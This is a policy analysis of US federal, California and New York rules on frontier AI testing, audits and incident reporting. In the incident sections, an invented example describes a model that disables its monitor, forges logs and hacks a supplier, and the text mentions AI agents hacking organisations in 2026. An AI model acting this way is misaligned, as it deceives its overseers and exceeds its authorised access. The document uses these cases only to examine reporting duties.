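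In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre would be industry's main point of contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and focus on national security risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Under the Action Plan, published in July, CAISI was to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers.

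The single point of contact is close to OpenAI's proposal, and the institute kept its testing work, as Anthropic had asked. Both matches are evidence of the companies' influence, but a voluntary scheme was likely anyway, because the president had campaigned against Biden's order and his government described regulation as a burden on American companies.

OpenAI and Google got less of what they wanted on state laws. Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, which is much weaker than overriding those rules. The same month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

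### The 2026 order on testing before release

In 2026 the White House returned to testing because of new models' hacking abilities. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump said he rejected it because he did not want to hinder the American lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

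On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which BGR called a scaled-back version. Executive orders do not require public comment, so there is no docket that might show what requests led to the cuts. The account of Sacks's role suggests that a private objection from one well-placed person can achieve more than a formal consultation response, but it is second-hand and does not establish that he spoke for any company.

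The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of how capable models are at cyber operations.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
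3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The trigger is a capability threshold of the kind ITIF had wanted in 2024. Such a threshold is difficult to apply because the government can't tell whether a model meets it until someone has tested the model. The American maximum of 30 days is close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example of enough time, but the EU figure works as a minimum.

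Under Section 3(c), the testing provisions cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence, permit or preclearance. A developer can therefore decline to take part and release its model anyway. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the possible gaps in the scheme, along with criteria that cover too few models and reviews too short to find risks. Developers that cooperate may face more probing questions about training data and red-team results.

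The government has also acted outside the voluntary framework. According to the Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The possibility of such an order gives developers a reason to cooperate with "voluntary" tests, though they cannot know in advance what would prompt one.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finalised the framework in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems. The White House had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders could not check how extensive the access was or what developers had been promised in return.

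The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better placed to correct a technical error than to resist pressure from the agency, though adding them would still be better than having no outside assessment.

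### Private verifiers and emergency orders in Congress

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a different approach with a draft law, the Great American AI Act. It would override certain state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, developers would face new federal duties. The draft would also establish CAISI in law and give its director oversight of evaluations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

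Under the draft, private "independent verification organizations" licensed by CAISI would audit frontier developers, and a violation could cost $1 million. Industry critics attacked its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

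In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the private verifiers despite the criticism. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers. Only "very large" developers would have to retain one, meaning those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, measured over three years. Smaller developers would have lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new frontier model.

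A verifier could see a developer's unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to audit because two competent verifiers could value the same benefits very differently. The summary does not mention access to the model itself, so this is closer to a third-party audit than to an evaluation power.

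The bill is stronger on enforcement. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and need a new finding for each renewal. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

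The EU's rule on interim measures lacks these safeguards. The bill would also make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers some protection from improvised demands, but it would also remove any other powers a future government might have used in an emergency.

| | Trigger | What the developer provides | If it refuses | Outcome |
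|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule, 2024 | Training above 10^26 operations | Written answers, including its own test results | Compulsion or prosecution | Dropped |
| NIST agreements, 2024 | The developer signs | Major new models, before and after release | No penalty | Signed by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Order 14409, 2026 | Cyber capability above a classified level | The model, for up to 30 days | No penalty | Framework finalised in August 2026 |
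| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Training above 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending | Records and assessments, to a private verifier | Up to $1 million a day | Pending in committee |

The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party. The House sent it to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there.

Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

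Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill of their own. A year earlier, the two had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have created a true evaluation power by requiring developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over any material needed for the tests, which could include code and model weights.

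### Overriding state laws

The states have had more success than Congress in passing laws on frontier models, which gives developers a reason to want a federal law even if it brings new duties. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets, so the bar would apparently cover existing laws despite the word "new". States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for children. Their attorneys general could also opt in to enforce some of the federal duties.

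The argument for a single federal law is that a model goes on sale in every state at once, so without one, several audit regimes would examine the same safety plan. The risk is that Congress could remove state powers and then leave the federal replacement without enough staff or qualified verifiers. A three-year limit, as in the June draft, would at least force Congress to look at the results.

Following an earlier executive order on a national AI policy, the Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law does not concern tests of frontier models, but a win against it could encourage challenges to state laws that do.

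By late November, Senate Democrats were debating how to pass AI rules quickly in the next Congress, and one senator had proposed a select committee, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

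## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier models, both by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed the much less demanding SB 53 a year later. Neither bill gave the state a right to test models. The closest provision was a requirement for a yearly third-party audit of the developer. This requirement grew stronger during the lobbying over SB 1047, but Wiener dropped it from SB 53 eight days before the final vote.

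### SB 1047 before the summer of 2024

The April version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or that could be expected to perform as well as such models. It would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. Each year a senior executive would have certified to the Division, under penalty of perjury, that the company complied. The Division would also have issued safety guidance, and developers would have had to "implement all covered guidance" unless their model qualified for an exemption, so the guidance would have worked much like binding rules.

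The Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, could have sued over any violation. A court could then have imposed a fine of up to 10% of what the model cost to develop, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. The state would not have had to show that anyone had been harmed. But a judge could have issued an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), such as an order to delete a model's weights, only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

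At first, the Division could accredit firms to certify developers, but developers did not have to hire one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed mandatory audits from 2028. The California Legislature's text of 3 July struck out a clause that would have required a developer to get an accredited auditor's certificate before using or releasing a model. Instead, an auditor would check once a year whether the developer complied with the bill. This is easier on developers because a slow or hostile auditor can't delay a release.

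### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if she and Wiener changed it. Anthropic mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning lawsuits and fines before anything has gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken its leaders months to write, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a new agency with no experience of building these models could easily demand the wrong things.

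Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. A developer would publish a safety plan of its own design and tell the truth about following it. If weaknesses in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

Wiener amended SB 1047 on 15 August. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the version that passed two weeks later and with SB 53.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
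|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main tasks | No new regulator |
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or ignored safety plans, false statements and imminent danger | Fines only for harm or imminent danger; injunctions still possible for other violations | Fines for missing documents, unreported incidents and broken safety plans |
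| Let each company decide what its plan contains | Contents prescribed in detail | Company decides, within a list of topics |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Drop the duty of cloud providers to check their customers | Kept | No such duty |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Narrowed | Left out |

The legislature limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act against a developer that never published a safety plan. Under the final text, that developer would have faced the bill's main fine only if the failure caused harm or an imminent risk.

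The California Legislature's final text also switched the conditions for fines and injunctions. In April, the state had to show harm or an imminent threat to seek an injunction but not to seek a fine. By August, the bill set that condition only for fines. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explained that California law already limits injunctions to acts that threaten irreparable injury. Anthropic (2024) was less reassured, and in a second letter, to Newsom, called the remaining power "a vector for overreach".

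By contrast, lawmakers strengthened the audit requirement. They moved its start date from 2028 to 2026, gave auditors a right to the unredacted material they needed, and directed the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for them. Developers would have had to publish a redacted audit report and show the Attorney General the full one on request. Anthropic had not asked for the audit's removal in its July letter, but it warned in its August letter that poorly run audits might miss the core safety questions. Under the classification used here, lawmakers that summer dropped the Division, softened the power to fine and widened the audit.

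The evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill is unusually direct. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying that the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". The drafters of the EU code, by comparison, credited only unnamed "stakeholders". But Wiener had a reason to name Anthropic, since a governor might find it easier to sign a bill that a leading developer could accept. Calvin also attributed the end of the Division to several stakeholders' worries about overhead, so Anthropic was probably one of several that raised the issue.

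OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also wrote to Wiener, according to Techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. His letter came in the week after the amendments, so it can't have prompted them.

Anthropic told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". House Science Committee Democrats (2024) remained opposed. Their public letter to the Assembly's speaker acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems" with how the bill worked.

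### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He rejected the view that California should leave regulation to the federal government.

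In his veto message, Governor Newsom shared the industry's concern about innovation but did not criticize the audit or the Attorney General's powers, which had worried Anthropic most. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for stopping a bill it thought would have "stifled AI innovation".

Newsom later signed SB 53, which makes it doubtful that the threshold was decisive in his veto of SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a test of company revenue, so its main duties fall on an even smaller group of large developers. The biggest change was that the new bill placed a lighter burden on those developers. Newsom could fairly reply that a crude threshold matters less when the duties attached to it are light.

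### The working group and the audit of 2030

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. The group's leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published a draft for comment in March 2025 and the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June.

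The group favoured "trust but verify". It argued that disclosure alone is limited because developers can disclose only what they know, and they don't fully understand the risks of their own models. It called third-party risk assessment "essential" because outsiders far outnumber any company's testers, have more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial ties to the developer.

Commenters on the draft doubted that this was practical yet, citing an immature field of evaluators, a lack of standards, and the difficulty evaluators have in getting access to models. Developers are partly responsible for the access problem, since they decide which evaluators to let in.

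Wiener's SB 53 did not require audits when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee, but he agreed to add a requirement at a hearing on 16 July 2025. Under that version, large developers would have undergone an independent audit every year from 2030, according to the committee's analysis, *CalCompute* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The committee delayed the requirement because there was a shortage of auditors, and the profession would have had four years to develop.

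The auditor would have received all the information needed to judge whether the developer had followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough for anyone to tell. The developer would have kept the full report and sent the Attorney General a short summary. This audit would have been a weaker check than the one in SB 1047, and the auditor would not have had to test the model.

### The September cuts

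On 5 September, Wiener narrowed the bill in thirteen ways. The second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists these changes as made "to address opposition concerns".

| Part | After the July hearing | After 5 September | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None | Dropped |
| Disclosure about outside testers | How much access they had, and what limits the developer set | The extent of their involvement | Softened |
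| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Summary sent to the state in confidence | Softened |
| Duty to report unauthorised access to weights | Always | Only if it leads to death or injury | Softened |
| Duty to report a loss of control | After death, injury or property damage | After death or injury | Softened |
| Duty to report that a model has crossed the company's own danger threshold | Yes, the first time | None | Dropped |
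| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Softened |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | Softened |

By contrast, one change added a few basic duties for developers with little revenue that trained a model above the compute threshold. The July text had left low-revenue developers out.

The committee does not name anyone who asked for the audit's removal. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association were among the groups opposed to the bill. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it. In a joint letter, the last three thanked him for recent improvements and listed their remaining complaints. The audit had already been removed, so they no longer had a reason to object to it. Its removal is therefore consistent with a collective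 concession to industry, but the record doesn't tie it to one company or association.

Anthropic probably did not prompt Wiener to narrow SB 53. Its letter of support describes confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, which appear only in the September text, so the company was endorsing a bill he had already narrowed. It did welcome the bill's use of disclosure in place of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates."

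Wiener's statement in the September analysis describes the bill's main duties but does not explain why the audit requirement was removed. The committee noted that the requirement had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, but it gave no technical reason for the removal, such as new evidence that auditors would still be scarce in 2030.

The three associations also asked, unsuccessfully, for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any fine, less frequent reports on internal use, and no duty to justify redactions. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The working group had made the same point, and Newsom had in effect made it in his veto, but Wiener kept the revenue test.

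The Senate gave SB 53 final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) praised its "commonsense guardrails". His signing statement presented it as a model for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York later borrowed much of its text.

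### What developers must do

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year are "large" and have most of the duties:

- They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they must follow it. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack a model carries out by itself.
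- With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

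The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. It doesn't protect contractors. The committee noted that this excludes outside red-teamers and auditors, who are among the people most likely to notice that a company's published account of a test is wrong.

Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but they face no fine under this clause for failing to do so.

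### An incident under SB 53

Suppose a company called Tarn has yearly revenue of $3 billion and uses an unreleased model to write its software. On 2 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been switching off the tool that monitors it and writing false log entries to hide this. While unmonitored, the model also broke into a supplier's system and caused $4 million in damage.

Nobody is hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion, so three of the law's four kinds of critical incident don't apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Tarn's model did that outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tarn is the first to judge whether it does, and has an obvious interest in the answer.

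If Tarn decides that the condition is met, it must report by 17 March. The report includes the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The Office of Emergency Services must review it and may pass it on to other officials. The law gives the office no right to see the logs, question the engineers or run the model. Public yearly statistics may eventually include the incident, without naming the company.

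If Tarn decides that the condition is not met, the state may never learn of the incident unless an employee reports it. If the Attorney General finds out and wins in court, the fine for a single failure to report would be at most $1 million, about 0.03% of Tarn's revenue.

The July text would have required Tarn to report in any case, because it covered this kind of deception whether or not it increased risk, and it covered a loss of control that damaged property. The September changes also affected stolen weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Tarn's best model, Tarn would not have to report the theft as a critical incident until it led to death or injury, when a warning would be of little use.

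The same limits would apply to real events such as those of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. In California, such break-ins are reportable only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

### Disclosure or audits

The best argument for SB 53's approach rests on how little anyone knows about good safety practice. An auditor needs a standard to audit against. If the state writes one too early, companies may keep working to satisfy it even after research has moved on. If companies write their own, a careless plan will pass as long as the company follows it. Either way, passing the audit would reassure the public without showing much about the actual danger. A published framework doesn't certify safety, and rivals, journalists and researchers can criticise it. Anthropic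 expected this approach to produce a "race to the top" with little burden.

Disclosure also binds companies more than it may seem to. Several developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but could have abandoned them under commercial pressure. Now a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined.

But the state has little means of discovering such a breach, as the committee argued in July when it compared developers to students who grade their own exams. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but SB 53 lacks the clause in SB 1047 that would have let the Attorney General see them on request. The state can demand documents under ordinary court rules once the Attorney General sues, but it needs grounds to sue first.

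Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A framework that commits a developer to "appropriate testing" is much harder to violate than one that names the tests. The 2030 audit would have addressed this, because the auditor would have had to judge whether the framework was clear enough to check.

Anthropic's letters from 2024 support parts of this reply. The company told Newsom that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify" that developers followed their plans. It listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable. It warned that with transparency alone, a company could announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It therefore wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 contains no such liability rule.

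The shortage of auditors justified delaying the audit requirement, and the July text already delayed it until 2030. It was a weaker reason to delete the requirement altogether, because firms are more likely to train auditors if they know there will be demand for them. Still, the audit California gave up was less than a power to evaluate models. It would have compared a company's conduct with the company's own plan and given the state a brief summary, so a dangerous model could have passed if the plan's requirements were too weak.

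### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on critical incidents, and the Attorney General on whistleblowers' complaints. These reports will be the first official accounts of how the law works, and their contents must be anonymized and aggregated.

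By the same date, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The July text would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Any change now requires a new law. Congress may act before the legislature does, since the pending FRONTIER Act would override SB 53's main duties.

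## New York: the RAISE Act after passage

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. The New York bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, which SB 53 does not forbid. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to replace it. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53 and leaves out the ban.

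New Yorkers call this kind of deal a chapter amendment. The governor signs a bill as it stands, and the legislature passes the changes she wants in its next session. The law firm Davis Polk describes the amendments as a condition of Hochul's approval. She had leverage because she could have vetoed the bill and, unlike a federal agency, did not have to invite or answer comments on her changes.

The new text reached the governor on 20 March 2026 and she signed it a week later, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The original act, which banned the release of dangerous models, was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, so the ban seems to have been in force, at least on paper, for about eight days.

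### From March 2025 to March 2026

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. The table compares the version Bores introduced in March (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), the version that passed in June (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and the final text from the New York State Senate.

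| Part | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Dropped before passage |
| Release of a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Banned | Banned | No ban | Dropped after passage |
| State access to the unpublished parts of a safety plan | Attorney General, on request | Attorney General and homeland security division, on request | No right to ask, though a rule might add one | Dropped for now |
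| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Survived, with a faster track |
| Incidents to report | Broad list | Broad list | Narrower list, as in California | Softened |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the cost of training compute | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | Softened twice |
| Responsible office | Attorney General | Attorney General and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | Widened |
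| Power to write rules | None | None | New office | Widened |
| Registration | None | None | Every two years, with a fee | Widened |

The legislature removed the audit requirement before Hochul was involved. Under the March version, a third party would have checked each year whether a developer complied with the bill's main section, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the report. Because that section included the release ban, the auditor would have had to consider whether the developer had released a dangerous model. That is harder to judge than whether a developer followed its own plan, which was the main focus of California's proposed audit for 2030.

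Legislators also cut the March version's protections for employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who report dangers. The printed bills include no reasons for either cut.

The final law keeps only limited provisions on outside testing. A large developer's safety framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

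The June text would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, a duty the final law omits. Those records might have been as useful as the ban to an authority checking a company's results, although the June text did not give officials a direct right to see them.

### What the release ban would have done

Under the June text, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a developer from releasing a model, or to fine the developer afterwards. She would have had to show that the release created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through a model acting largely by itself.

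When Hochul signed the bill, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This complaint fits the ban well because the bill defined critical harm but not "unreasonable". A developer might have learned only in court how much risk was unreasonable.

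But courts routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, and Hochul could have asked for a definition instead of a deletion. Vagueness also can't explain the lower penalties, since $10 million is as specific as $1 million.

California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks replaced the ban. A developer whose framework sets loose limits can comply and still release a dangerous model.

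The maximum penalty fell most for developers that had spent the most on training compute. For a developer that had spent $200 million, the March and June versions set the same maximum. A developer that had spent $2 billion would have faced up to $100 million for a first violation under the March version, $10 million under the June version and $1 million under the final law. The final law also omits the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction under the Act, though it preserves remedies under other laws.

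Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the test for a large developer also changed, from spending more than $100 million on training compute to having more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A new company that has raised billions from investors but sells little would have had all the duties under the June text. Now it has only the basic ones, such as publishing a short report on each model and reporting incidents, and the Act penalizes only large developers for breaking them.

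### Seventy-two hours, for fewer incidents

The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents changed less than any other part of the original bill. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer can't wait for a full investigation before reporting.

Tarn, the invented company in the California example, discovered on 2 March 2027 that its model had deceived it and broken into a supplier's system. If the incident qualified, Tarn would have to report it in New York by 5 March and in California by 17 March. Since almost every large developer operates in both states, companies will in practice plan for New York's deadline.

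Tarn's incident is less likely to qualify under the final law than under the June text. The June list included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of a developer's controls, provided the incident gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's four categories, so Tarn would again have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

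The June text would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if it raised the risk of critical harm, but the final law requires the developer to report the theft as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury.

### Lobbying while the bill awaited signature

Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied. The bill's sponsors said in their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists "spent millions attempting to kill or water down its safety requirements". Sponsors have an interest in making their opponents look formidable, so this is weak evidence of the amount spent, but it is consistent with Ha's account.

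Critics argued that the bill could slow innovation and fragment national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to how much authority the bill gave the Attorney General and state agencies. The final law does little to address that objection, because it lets an executive office write rules, which the June text did not. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes defended the bill by comparing its safeguards to seat belts and airbags.

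The developers' role is harder to establish. In *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, a Taiwanese news article, 張 (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill for a year, then came out in support a month after Hochul signed it. 張 presents the lobbying as something widely said and gives no source. The support is better sourced. 張 cites statements by OpenAI and Anthropic to *The New York Times* that similar laws in two large states were good for policy overall.

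According to the same report, representatives of the four companies would not promise at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 to withhold a model that had failed independent safety tests. Their answers suggest why a developer might accept the final law but not the June version, though the hearing came ten months after the deal.

The timing and direction of Hochul's changes are evidence that the industry as a whole influenced them, but they do not link any one company to the removal of the release ban.

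### The argument for matching California

Hochul publicly defended the changes on the grounds of uniformity. She said the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind, as quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*.

The practical argument for similar state laws is strong, and resembles the argument for a single federal law. A second, differently worded safety plan would cost a developer money without making its model safer. There was also a political argument. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that a week before Hochul signed, President Trump had issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. The White House's main complaint was a "patchwork" of conflicting rules, and it is harder to call the rules a patchwork when two large states have nearly the same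 law.

Uniformity does not determine which state should change its text, however, since California could have amended SB 53 to match New York's bill. New York changed its bill because SB 53 was already law and Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act, and perhaps also because she preferred SB 53's lighter requirements. If each state copies the last one to legislate, none will test whether a stricter rule works.

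By copying from SB 53, New York also adopted concessions that California had made to the bill's opponents. One is the condition on reporting stolen weights, which Senator Wiener included in his changes to SB 53. Companies that won a change in California did not need to ask for it again in New York, so a search of New York's records alone would miss their influence.

### A stronger office

The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the New York law's provisions "a marked departure" from California's law. The most important creates a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the move away from the Attorney General to alignment with California. Alignment can be only part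 of the reason, because California's law sends reports to an existing emergency office and creates no new regulator.

Large developers will each pay a proportional share of the New York office's costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement works more like a register than a licence, since the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act gives the office no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty.

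The office's power to write rules could matter more. Under section 1429, it may consider further reporting or publication duties, including requirements to provide information after an incident and to send safety frameworks to the office. Such rules could restore some of the access to full safety plans that the June text gave the Attorney General. A rule requiring access to the models themselves would be much easier to challenge, because the section mentions only information and nothing else in the Act provides for state testing.

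Sponsors may have given up the ban in return for this office, but no published account of the negotiations confirms this.

### Before January 2027

The department does not appear to have proposed any rules under section 1429 by early December 2026, so there are no comments to compare with a final text. Its two May letters on frontier AI are cybersecurity guidance for firms it already regulates and expressly not new rules, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI*.

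The department set a 10-day comment period before publication of another 2026 proposal and a 60-day period after it, the law firm Orrick (2026) reported. On that timetable, a RAISE rule would have needed to start by about 23 October to complete both periods before the law takes effect. The first developers will therefore probably have to comply with the statute alone, unless the department uses an emergency procedure.

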